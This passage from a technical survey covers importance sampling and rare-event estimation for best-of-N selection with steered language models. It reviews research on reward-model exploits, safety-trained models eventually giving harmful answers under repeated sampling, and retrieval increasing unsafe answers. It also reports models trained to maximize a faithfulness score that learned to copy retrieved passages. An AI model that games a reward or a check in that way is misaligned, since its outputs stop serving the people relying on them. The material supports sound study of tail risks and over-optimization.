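Meteorologists have run into the same problem with *particle filters*, which run many simulations of the atmosphere and weight each one by how well it fits new observations. In *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering*, Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues (2008) found that a simple system with 200 independent variables needs at least 10^11 simulations. The required number grows exponentially with the variance of the log-weights, which can differ from the number of variables.

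Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, proved that the largest normalized weight converges to one as the system grows, unless the number of simulations grows fast enough to keep up. A later review by Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, gives an approximation for badly degenerate weights:

average of 1/(largest weight) ≈ 1 + √(2 log M)/τ

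where τ is the standard deviation of the log-weights. For 16 responses of 10,000 tokens at 0.2 per token, τ is 20 and the largest weight is about 90% of the total. The reward model then has almost no say in which response comes back, since one candidate holds nearly all the weight whatever its score.

M has to grow as exp(τ²/2) to keep the largest weight steady. With τ = 4 this is e^8. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem gives the same figure, because when the log-weights are normal, the KL divergence is half their variance.

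### Clipping the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap large weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes clipping, truncation and masking as common in reinforcement learning for language models, although they introduce bias. In the 400-token example, capping every weight at 1 raises the effective fraction from one in nine million to 6.6%. But responses that are more probable under p than under q, which make up 98% of p's output and 2% of q's, receive only 50% of the total weight after capping.

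Capping does leave a usable guarantee about p. With a cap of c and a large pool, the reweighted distribution is min(p, c·q)/Z, where Z is the average capped weight, so no response is more than 1/Z times as likely as it is under p. Here Z is 0.046, which makes the factor 22, so best-of-16 from the capped distribution is at most 16 × 22 = 352 times as likely as p to produce a harmful response. Z is easier to estimate than R, the largest value of q/p, because the cap prevents a few enormous weights from dominating the average.

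Vehtari and colleagues reduce the bias by replacing the largest weights with values from the fitted Pareto curve. This helps when k is moderately high, but they still advise against trusting the result when k is above the threshold.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares other ways to reduce the variance of the product in reinforcement learning. Weighting each token by its own ratio has low variance but ignores that the earlier tokens were also sampled from a different distribution. Multiplying the ratios up to the current token corrects for the earlier tokens exactly, without adding noise from later ones. This partial product suits training, which updates the model token by token, but best-of-N needs the full product because a reward model scores the finished response.

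A third method divides the log-weight by the response's length. In the 400-token case, this reduces its standard deviation from 4 to 0.01. The weights are then almost equal, so the effective sample size is high, but the procedure amounts to ordinary best-of-N from q.

### Reweighting while the response is being written

*Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the weights in stages. It extends M partial responses in parallel and multiplies each one's weight by the latest token ratios. When the effective sample size falls too low, it *resamples*, copying partial responses with large weights, dropping those with small weights, and resetting the weights to be equal, so that less computation goes to extending low-weight responses.

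The method is most useful when the target includes the reward, as in a *tilted distribution*, which multiplies p by the exponential of the scaled reward and renormalizes. But the reward can be computed only when the response is complete. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train *twist functions* to estimate from a partial response how well its continuations will score on average. If the target is favorable book reviews, a draft that begins "I hate" gets a low twist value, and the sampler can drop it immediately. Errors in the twists make the sampler less efficient but do not change the final target.

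Zhao and colleagues also prove that the weights vary least at each step when the next-token distribution is p multiplied by the twist. A steering prompt helps to the extent that it approximates this product, by favoring tokens that lead to high reward and otherwise leaving p unchanged. If the target is p itself, the twist is constant and the best proposal is the unsteered model, which needs no weights.

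*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for another target, the *power distribution*. This distribution gives a whole response y probability proportional to p(y)^α, with α above 1, so it favors responses that are already likely under the model. If each token is drawn from a next-token distribution q that depends only on the text so far, its incremental weight is p^α/q. The average of this weight under q is the sum of p^α over the vocabulary, whatever q is. Its average square is the sum of p^(2α)/q, which is smallest when q is proportional to p^α, as in ordinary sampling at temperature 1/α. The incremental weight is then the same for every token that could come next.

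A candidate's weight still depends on the text so far. Candidates with stretches where the model is uncertain lose weight relative to those where it is confident, and these differences accumulate. Azizi and colleagues reduce the early differences by raising α gradually over the first 100 tokens.

They tested the method with 64 candidates and α = 4 on MATH500, a set of math problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low-temperature sampling alone solved 69.0%. Adding weights and resampling raised this to 76.1% and took about one and a half times as long as standard decoding. Here the correction improved the answers because the target was better than the proposal. In separate runs, switching off resampling lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and switching off the gradual increase in α lowered it by 2.2.

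Resampling reduces diversity among the candidates. After a typical resampling step, only about 14 of the 64 candidates had distinct ancestors. The standard resampling rules all delete some candidates to equalize the weights, so *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) changes the rule to preserve more diversity. Candidates that share an opening are also no longer independent draws, so the proofs of the usual KL and win-rate bounds do not cover a best-of-N choice among them.

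Even with the best stepwise proposal, exp(KL) grows exponentially with response length. In an example from Snyder's review, this proposal cut the variance of the log-weights by a factor of five. The same cut in the 400-token case would lower exp(KL) from about 3,000 to 5, but responses five times as long would bring it back to 3,000. Snyder adds that resampling cannot repair deficient weights, because it can only copy existing candidates.

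### Steering less

Another way to avoid enormous weights is to draw half of the candidates from p. The proposal is then an even mixture of p and q, so no weight can exceed 2 and the effective fraction is at least one half, however strong the steering. In the 400-token example, though, a typical steered candidate has a weight of 0.0007 and a typical unsteered one has a weight of nearly 2, so the procedure avoids enormous weights by nearly ignoring the steered half.

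Milder steering keeps the steered candidates relevant. The variance of the log-weights grows with the square of the per-token difference, so small reductions in that difference help a great deal. The last column in the table shows how far best-of-16 from q can move from p without reweighting, using the earlier Rényi bound with the best choice of α.

| Log-ratio spread per token | KL(p‖q) over 400 tokens | Effective fraction | Limit on KL(q_16‖p) without reweighting |
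|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 1 in 9 million | 17.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.8% | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 37% | 4.3 |

The weights are usable at a spread of 0.05, where the uncorrected output is already within 4.3 nats of p, but they fail at 0.2, where a developer would most want a correction.

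## Estimating rare outcomes from steered samples

Weights that fail to reproduce the whole of p can still give good estimates of how often p gives one rare kind of response. Such estimates are useful for best-of-N because the response it returns is in the top 1/N of the sampled model's score distribution at least 63% of the time, and in the top 3/N at least 95% of the time. With N = 390, nearly all the output therefore comes from responses that make up less than 1% of what the model writes.

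In the three-answer example, best-of-390 from p returns the exploit H 3.8% of the time. If H were ten times as common, that figure would be 32%. We could hardly distinguish the two cases by testing a thousand answers from p, because the sample would contain no H 90% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second.

### Counting with weights

Let E be a set of responses, such as all the exploits, and let μ be its probability under p. The plain method is to draw M responses from p and estimate μ as the share that fall in E. The relative standard error of this estimate (the standard error divided by μ) is √((1−μ)/(μM)). For H, with μ = 0.0001, reducing this error to 10% takes about a million draws.

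The weighted method draws from q instead and reports

(1/M) × (sum of p(y)/q(y) over the draws that fall in E)

Here q has to cover only the responses in E. In the example, each H has a weight of 0.01 and H makes up 1% of the steered draws, so the relative standard error is √(0.99/(0.01M)). This error falls to 10% at 9,900 draws, about a hundredth of the number needed with plain sampling.

Steering helps here without breaking any guarantees, because the developer keeps the importance weights. The unweighted share of H, about 1%, estimates how often q gives H. A developer needs the weighted share to run best-of-N on p and the unweighted share to run it on q, and can compute both from the same 9,900 draws.

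Responses outside E add nothing to the sum, so their weights don't matter. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the relative variance of a single draw into two parts:

(1−r)/r + D/r

Here r is the probability of E under q, and D is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' distributions within E. The first part is large if E is still rare after steering, and the second is large if steering favors some responses in E over others. D is zero in the example because H is a single answer. For a set of long responses, D can be very large because each weight is still a product over tokens.

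Both parts are zero for the proposal that gives each response y in E probability p(y)/μ and every other response probability zero. Every draw then has weight μ, so one draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but it shows that good steering for this purpose makes bad responses common and keeps their relative probabilities the same as under p.

### Efficiency as events get rarer

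In rare-event theory, a proposal's efficiency depends on how fast the number of draws it needs grows as μ shrinks. The best case is *bounded relative error*, where the relative variance stays below a fixed limit, so one-in-a-billion events need no more draws than one-in-a-thousand events.

*Logarithmic efficiency* is a weaker standard. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (Guyader and Touchette, 2020) treats it as the same thing as asymptotic efficiency. Let s be the average squared weight, counting draws outside E as zero, which is always at least μ². A proposal is logarithmically efficient if log s / log μ approaches 2 as μ shrinks. The number of draws needed may then grow, but more slowly than any power of 1/μ. For plain sampling, s equals μ, so the ratio is 1.

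The steering in the example raises the probability of H from 0.0001 to its square root, 0.01. If it did this for every event, with equal weights within each event, the ratio would be 1.5. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-hundred-million event with 10% accuracy would then take about a million steered draws, compared with ten billion plain ones. Despite this large reduction, the steering would not be logarithmically efficient.

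Proofs that a proposal is efficient usually concern queues, random walks and other systems with a known structure. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, note that efficient proposals are hard to construct in practice and study how the estimates behave under proposals that need not be optimal. A system prompt written for another purpose surely produces a proposal of this kind.

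### When there is a second route to the event

The classical method for choosing a proposal is to find the most likely way for the rare event to happen and shift the sampling toward it. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that this can be worse than not shifting at all. In their examples, the variance can shrink more slowly than that of plain sampling, grow as the event gets rarer, or be infinite. In all of these examples, the event can happen in more than one way.

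The effect appears even with a single normal variable. Suppose we want to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable is above 3 or below −3.5. Values above 3 are more likely, so the recipe moves the mean to 3. Plain sampling has a relative variance of about 630 per draw, while the shifted proposal's is about a billion. Nearly all of the shifted proposal's variance comes from values below −3.5, which it produces once in 25 billion draws and which carry weights above three million. A practical run contains none of these values, so the estimate settles near 0.00135 when the true probability is 0.00158.

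A prompt can do the same thing. Suppose p also gives a second bad answer, J, once in ten thousand times, so the true probability of a bad answer under p is 0.0002. J is a one-line reply saying the result is obvious, and the reward model overrates it too. A prompt for complete and rigorous answers makes H a hundred times as likely but cuts the probability of J to one in a billion. A run of 9,900 steered draws will contain about 99 H's and almost certainly no J, so the estimate will be near 0.0001, with an apparent error of 10%.

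The usual checks on the weights do not detect this error. The H's all have the same weight, and the missing J's lower the average raw weight by only 0.0001, far less than its sampling noise of about 0.0065. A developer who relied on the estimate would expect best-of-390 from p to return a bad answer 3.8% of the time, but the actual rate would be 7.5%.

### Keeping some unsteered draws

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed including the target distribution as one component of the proposal. If a share α of the responses come from p and the rest from q, the proposal is m = αp + (1−α)q. Since m is at least αp, every weight satisfies

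p/m ≤ 1/α

The average squared weight over E under m equals the average weight over E under p, which is at most μ/α. So a *defensive mixture* needs at most about 1/α times as many draws as plain sampling, however badly the prompt misses part of the event.

The next table shows how much sampling it takes to estimate the combined probability of H and J to within 10%. The second prompt in the last row does the reverse of the first, making J a hundred times as likely and cutting H to one in a billion.

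| Source of draws | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| All from p | 500,000 |
| All from the first prompt | 25 billion |
| Half from p, half from the first prompt | 505,000 |
| 10% from p, 90% from the first prompt | 2.5 million |
| 10% from p, 45% from each of two prompts | 11,000 |

The unsteered share is a safeguard and doesn't by itself reduce the number of samples needed. The large reduction comes from covering the second route, as Glasserman and Wang did to repair their examples. *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) also responds to those examples by using mixtures of shifted proposals. But writing a prompt for the second route requires knowing that the route exists.

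Including draws from p also doesn't reliably correct the estimate in a short run. With 9,900 draws, 10% of them from p, there is a 91% chance that no J appears and the estimate stays near 0.0001. If one does appear, its weight of about 10 raises the estimate to 0.0011, more than five times the true value. The developer can at least tell from the large jump that something is wrong.

Owen and Zhou (2000) later refined the mixtures by adding correction terms with known averages, which keep the variance within a small multiple of what the best single component would give. *Two-Stage Importance Sampling With Mixture Proposals* (Li, Tan and Chen, 2013) uses a first batch of draws to decide how much of each component to include. With rare failures, that first batch could miss J and lead the developer to cut the component that would have found it.

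### Tests with random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested these ideas at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They fed random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish words, to small language models with one, two or four layers. For each of eight input distributions, they asked how often the model's top choice for the next token was a given target. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to get reference values and chose 256 targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

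Two of the methods used importance sampling, shifting the inputs toward tokens that raised the target's score and weighting each input by p/q. This ratio was easy to compute because Wu and Hilton had specified the input distribution themselves, with each token drawn independently.

The other two methods did not need the ratio p/q. They fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and estimated the probability from its tail. The better of the two split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part as if they were independent, which turned n samples into n² synthetic ones.

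Both importance sampling methods had lower average error than both extrapolation methods. The error measure depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate and is larger for underestimates than for overestimates of the same factor. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, and one ten times too high has an error of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have infinite error, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the known probabilities.

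Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this adjustment uses the known answers, which nobody would have in real use. Without it, importance sampling on the same benchmark often returned zero for the rarest targets because it found no input that triggered them. The recombination method then became the strongest of the older methods.

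Parulekar and Liu also tried *splitting*, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. In the three-answer example, about 1% of answers from p score at least 1, and about 1% of those are H, so two easy estimates replace one hard one. The second estimate requires fresh samples from the high scorers alone. Parulekar and Liu drew these samples using a random walk through the model's activations, again without using p/q. When the error measure treated over- and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When the measure penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method won because it tended to overestimate, so a safety auditor might well prefer it even though it is less accurate.

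Wu and Hilton have another reason for wanting methods that don't search for examples. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Importance sampling would return zero because it wouldn't find such an input.

Splitting also works on models accessible only through an interface. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often prompts from an artificial distribution cause extremely long or repetitive responses. They tested ten open models on both behaviors and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on length only, with as few as 200 queries. They warn that these reference measurements do not estimate how often real users would see the behavior.

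### Tests with random responses

All of those tests used deterministic decoding, so the only randomness came from the input. Best-of-N relies on randomly sampling different responses to one fixed query.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often five safety-trained models would answer harmful requests. Under deterministic decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 such requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A reward model that gives high scores to compliance could select those answers.

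To find rare harmful answers with less sampling, Angell and colleagues steered each model by adding a vector to its internal activations that made it less likely to refuse. They then weighted the steered responses by p/q. The resulting estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The plain-sampling estimates are rough, though. An estimate of 0.001 rests on ten harmful answers and could easily be off by a factor of nearly two. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers.

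Angell and colleagues' proposal also mixes in the target model, but at each token instead of for each response. This keeps every weight finite, but the cap on a response's weight is now the product of the caps on its token ratios. If the target model supplies half of the mixture at every token, each ratio is at most 2, and the weight of a 100-token response can reach 2^100, or about 10^30. A defensive mixture of whole responses with the same share would cap the weight at 2. They also switch back to sampling from the target model after a set number of tokens, which limits how many ratios are multiplied.

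Their most striking result for steering is that the tail depends heavily on wording. They had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The lower estimate is far too small to verify with 10,000 samples, and it could be too low if it missed a route to a harmful answer. But even if the true chance had been one in a thousand, rewording would have raised it 190-fold. A limit on harmful answers derived from one phrasing of a query is therefore poor evidence about another phrasing.

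Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated the chances of rarer events by training a separate proposal for each one. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty that keeps the proposal from concentrating on a few ways of producing it. Most of the 319 events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. Such events are artificial, but they allow accurate reference values down to one in a billion, calculated by adding up the model's probability for the token at each step until it first appears.

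For 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 weighted draws gave estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs. Plain sampling needed about 92 million draws for the same accuracy. With only 128 weighted draws, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 15 for events rarer than one in 10 million. But training each proposal takes 38,400 responses, so for a single event as common as H in the example, training and sampling together used more computing than plain sampling.

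In the experiments, the method's advantage over plain sampling also shrank when the event could happen in more ways. When the event was three particular words appearing in a fixed order, the method needed 2,090 times fewer samples than plain sampling. When the words could appear in any order, the event was three times as likely, but the method needed only 196 times fewer samples.

Other methods sample responses without training a proposal. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk over complete responses, guided by a score. In the comparison by Yang, Mittal and colleagues, this method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports estimates between 0.00005 and 0.00013 for an event of roughly H's rarity, depending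 on which of the model's internal representations guided the sampling.

### Forecasting the top 1/n

Another approach extrapolates to the rare event instead of sampling it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows some bad behavior. It aims to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which it approximates as the cutoff for the top 1/n of the distribution of these probabilities. The same approximation is used to estimate where best-of-N's output falls, but for responses instead of queries.

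Jones and colleagues found that −log of this top probability tends to follow a power law in n. Suppose the top 1% of queries begins at an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 100,000. Then −log falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. If it falls by another sixth each time the fraction of queries shrinks tenfold, the top 0.001% begins at about 0.0003. In practice, they fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

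The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used as few as 100 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, as a stand-in for the chance of getting useful instructions, because measuring that probability takes a single run of the model.

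The forecasts don't require p/q, but they assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries and that the model stays the same. A new system prompt changes the elicitation probability of every query, and the paraphrasing results suggest that the change can be large. The developer would have to measure the test queries again with the new prompt, which takes little compute if a few hundred queries are enough.

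A harder problem is that extrapolation assumes the tail follows the same pattern as the data. In the three-answer example, a thousand answers from p would most likely contain only A's and G's, and the proxy reward equals the true reward for both. No curve fitted to them would predict an answer whose proxy reward is slightly higher than G's but whose true reward is zero.

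## Experiments that change the prompt, the retrieved text or the base model

Most developers who steer a model before running best-of-N do not correct for the steering. Experiments on such systems mostly measure whether the answers improve. Few measure how far the output moves from the unsteered model or when extra samples start to do harm, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about the guarantees.

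### Choosing a prompt for best-of-N

Mahmud and colleagues tested how the best prompt depends on N, using Llama-3.3-70B and 1,000 queries from the Helpful-Harmless benchmark. They compared two prompts at N up to 24. They scored each response for helpfulness and harmlessness, combined the scores with adjustable weights, and subtracted a penalty for generating the responses. The better prompt and the best N both changed with the weights. One prompt was always better when helpfulness counted for more.

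They use an example with two queries to show that changing N alone can reverse the ranking of two prompts. An uneven prompt gets one query right 40% of the time and the other 90%, while a steady prompt gets each right 62% of the time. Their example uses majority voting, which returns the most common answer, but it adapts easily to best-of-N with a perfect checker. Best-of-N then succeeds whenever at least one draw is correct, so a success rate of θ becomes 1 − (1−θ)^N.

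| N | Uneven prompt (40% and 90%) | Steady prompt (62% and 62%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.935 | 0.979 |

The uneven prompt does better than the steady prompt with one draw but worse with two. Extra draws help little on a query that the prompt already solves 90% of the time, so best-of-N favors prompts that do reasonably well on every query. The ranking also reverses under majority voting, but there it happens because wrong answers usually win the vote on the uneven prompt's harder query. With ten votes, the uneven prompt drops to 0.63 and the steady prompt rises to 0.77.

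Mahmud and colleagues then ran a larger search on six tasks, two of them synthetic. For the two real tasks that used best-of-N, Helpful-Harmless and summarization, they chose among 20 prompts and values of N up to 32. Across the six tasks, choosing the prompt and N together improved the cost-adjusted score by up to 25% over choosing them separately, and by up to 50% over choosing only a prompt. Picking the best single-sample prompt first and tuning N afterwards worked particularly badly on summarization. Some prompts that looked good with one sample gained little from additional samples.

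These results are good evidence that prompts and sample counts interact, but they can't reveal over-optimization. The best-of-N tasks measure the same reward-model score that selection maximizes, minus the cost. The expected maximum of N scores never falls as N grows, so these curves can fall only because of the cost. A prompt that made exploits common would look like a success. In the three-answer example, the steered model q has a higher average proxy reward than p at every N, even where q's true reward has collapsed.

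### Varying the prompt between samples

A developer can also give each sample a different prompt. The proofs for mixed prompts show that this can help selection, but they don't give the size of the gain in practice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, measured the gain on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. They had GPT-4o-mini write 100 programs for each problem and counted a problem as solved if at least one program passed all the hidden tests.

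| Text added to the prompt | Problems solved | Similarity between programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 0.215 |
| Varied roles, such as "mentor" | 82.6% | 0.206 |
| Varied problem-solving instructions | 89.9% | 0.163 |
| Grammatical but irrelevant text | 81.6% | 0.217 |

The varied instructions cut the share of unsolved problems from 17.9% to 10.1% and also produced the least similar programs. The other two changes moved the result by only half a point, which could easily be noise. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of instruction quality, though, because a good problem-solving instruction might raise the success rate even if every sample used the same one.

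Wang and colleagues also prove that varying the prompt helps under two conditions. *Dispersion* requires that the model's chance of failing on a query depend on the prompt, with the log of that probability varying across prompts by at least μ on average. *Fidelity* requires that no prompt be much worse overall than the original. If the developer used any single prompt for all N attempts, the share of queries on which every attempt failed would have to be at most 1 + ε times the share with the original prompt.

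Let F(N) be the share of queries on which all N attempts fail with the original prompt, and V(N) the share when each attempt uses a fresh random prompt. F(∞) and V(∞) are the shares that remain unsolved however many attempts the model gets. The theorem states that

V(N) ≤ [F(N) − F(∞)]/(1 + C_N) + V(∞), with V(∞) ≤ F(∞)

where C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1+ε). Varied prompts therefore leave no more queries permanently unsolved, and they reduce the remaining failures faster.

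Suppose one prompt solves algebra questions 90% of the time and geometry questions 10% of the time, another does the reverse, and half the questions are algebra and half are geometry. Every approach below has a 50% chance of success per draw.

| Two draws per question | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Both from the same prompt | 59% |
| Each from a randomly chosen prompt | 75% |
| One from each prompt | 91% |

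Using the same prompt twice mostly repeats its weaknesses. But the example satisfies fidelity perfectly, since neither prompt is worse overall, and the theorem relies heavily on fidelity. Wang and colleagues treat fidelity more as a guideline for choosing prompts than as an assumption, and they recommend checking whether a change harms quality before using it.

One experiment tested the tradeoff between variety and fidelity by adding text of increasing relevance to math and programming questions, with 40 attempts per question. From least to most relevant, the additions were ideas for baking recipes, loosely related ideas, ideas for solving the actual question, rephrasings of the question, and a word-for-word repetition of it. Success rose with relevance up to the ideas for solving the question, then fell. The recipes and the repetition did not improve success and sometimes reduced it.

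On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of tokens more random, generally helped. Varied prompts helped further at each temperature, so they are not just a substitute for a higher one.

A perfect checker, however, rules out over-optimization, because more attempts can never turn a solved problem into an unsolved one. The steering in the three-answer example would look excellent under such a checker, because it raises the chance that at least one of 16 answers is good from 15% under p to 99.7% under q, and that chance keeps rising with N. But with the flawed reward model, true reward under q collapses at large N.

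When the reward model is flawed, varied prompts help best-of-N find both good answers and answers that exploit the model's errors. If a developer takes 15 draws from p and one from q, best-of-16 is seven times as likely to return the exploit H as it is with 16 draws from p, but average true reward also rises from 0.573 to 0.692. Wang and colleagues report that the benefit of variety persists when a language model judges the answers, which is closer to the usual setting for alignment. They also find that it can disappear under majority voting, where one correct answer among many wrong ones doesn't win.

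### Best-of-N with retrieved text

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) combined best-of-N with retrieval in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to imitate human demonstrators who searched the web through a text-based browser and answered questions with references. They then sampled up to 64 answers and returned the one that a reward model ranked highest. Each answer came from its own browsing session, so the usual best-of-N bounds apply to the distribution of answers averaged over possible searches.

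Human raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. For long answers, which rarely repeat, the N/(N+1) formula implies that the reward model would score the selected answer higher about 98% of the time. A reward model's win rate is therefore a poor measure of what people prefer, even when selection clearly helps.

Nakano and colleagues also changed the proposal by training the model further with reinforcement learning against the reward model. Comparing single answers, raters preferred this model to the imitation model 58% of the time. With best-of-N, though, switching to the new model added little. They suggest that reinforcement learning and best-of-N both exploit the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimize, and that reinforcement learning makes the samples less varied. They also note that the reward model's training data came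 mostly from the imitation model and from best-of-N, so it may have been less robust to the new model's answers. Their results don't show which of these explanations is right, but the last is an example of measuring reward error on the wrong model.

*Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) samples N chains of searches and picks the chain for which the model assigns the lowest probability to the sentence "No relevant information found". This score estimates whether the search succeeded, but no reward model judges the final answer.

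*RTTC* (2025) uses a reward model to decide whether to retrieve. If the plain answer scores below a threshold, the system writes a second answer using retrieved text and returns it if it scores higher than the plain one. Otherwise, the system briefly trains the model on the retrieved examples and returns either the trained model's answer or the retrieval-based one, whichever scores higher. The plain answer is no longer an option at this last step, so the protection of having an unsteered candidate is lost.

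None of these three studies measures the KL divergence between the selected output and the model without retrieval, or how the best N changes when retrieval is added. The clearest evidence of over-optimization with retrieved text comes from reinforcement learning instead. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to maximize *faithfulness*, the share of sentences in an answer that an automated checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. A model can raise this score by copying sentences from the passages. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers.

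| Training | Faithfulness | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Exact match with reference answers, which stands in for true reward here, fell in every case while faithfulness rose. With the KL penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but the model refused more often and wrote shorter answers. The baseline for the penalty was the model with the passages in its context, which corresponds to q, so the penalty did not limit what retrieval itself had changed.

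Best-of-N would probably favor copying too. Before any training, Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and found that those with more copied text scored higher for every model and question set they tried. Copied sentences are in fact better supported, but support is only part of what readers want. In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of sentences the model wrote itself. A model would almost never reproduce a passage word for word if retrieval hadn't put it in the context, so tests without retrieval would be very unlikely to find the problem.

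### Retrieval and harmful answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) measures more directly how retrieval changes a model's behavior, though without best-of-N. The researchers gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and an automated judge labeled the responses. Eight models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly by giving many more unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

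This increase is enough to break a guarantee based on tests without retrieval. If we treat these shares as average probabilities, plain best-of-16 from Llama-3-8B can give unsafe answers at most 16 × 0.3% = 4.8% of the time, however the reward model ranks them. With retrieval, a single sampled answer is unsafe more often than that.

Harmful documents explain only part of the increase. An and colleagues found that 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question, and that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the documents were safe. Models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways, such as turning a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading the police. They also sometimes added harmful details from their training, even though they were instructed to use only the documents.

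The effect varied widely between models. With safe documents, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell from 3.4% to 2.2% for Gemma-7B, apparently because that model was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions that came with relevant passages. The prompts with and without retrieval also contained different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents.

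In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by choosing which documents the models received. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, so a lower share is safer.

| Model | No documents | Random documents | Same topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
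| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Random documents made every model safer, so a long context alone doesn't explain the harm. Part of the improvement came from models replying that the documents lacked the information, which is less reassuring than a refusal because the request is harmful. Including the answer made every model far less safe.

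A correct answer to a harmful question isn't always harmful, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three automated judges vote on whether each response was unsafe. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe. This supports the finding of An and colleagues that harmless documents can draw out harmful knowledge, but only for some models. The questions all had answers in Wikipedia, the models were fairly small, and each condition was run once.

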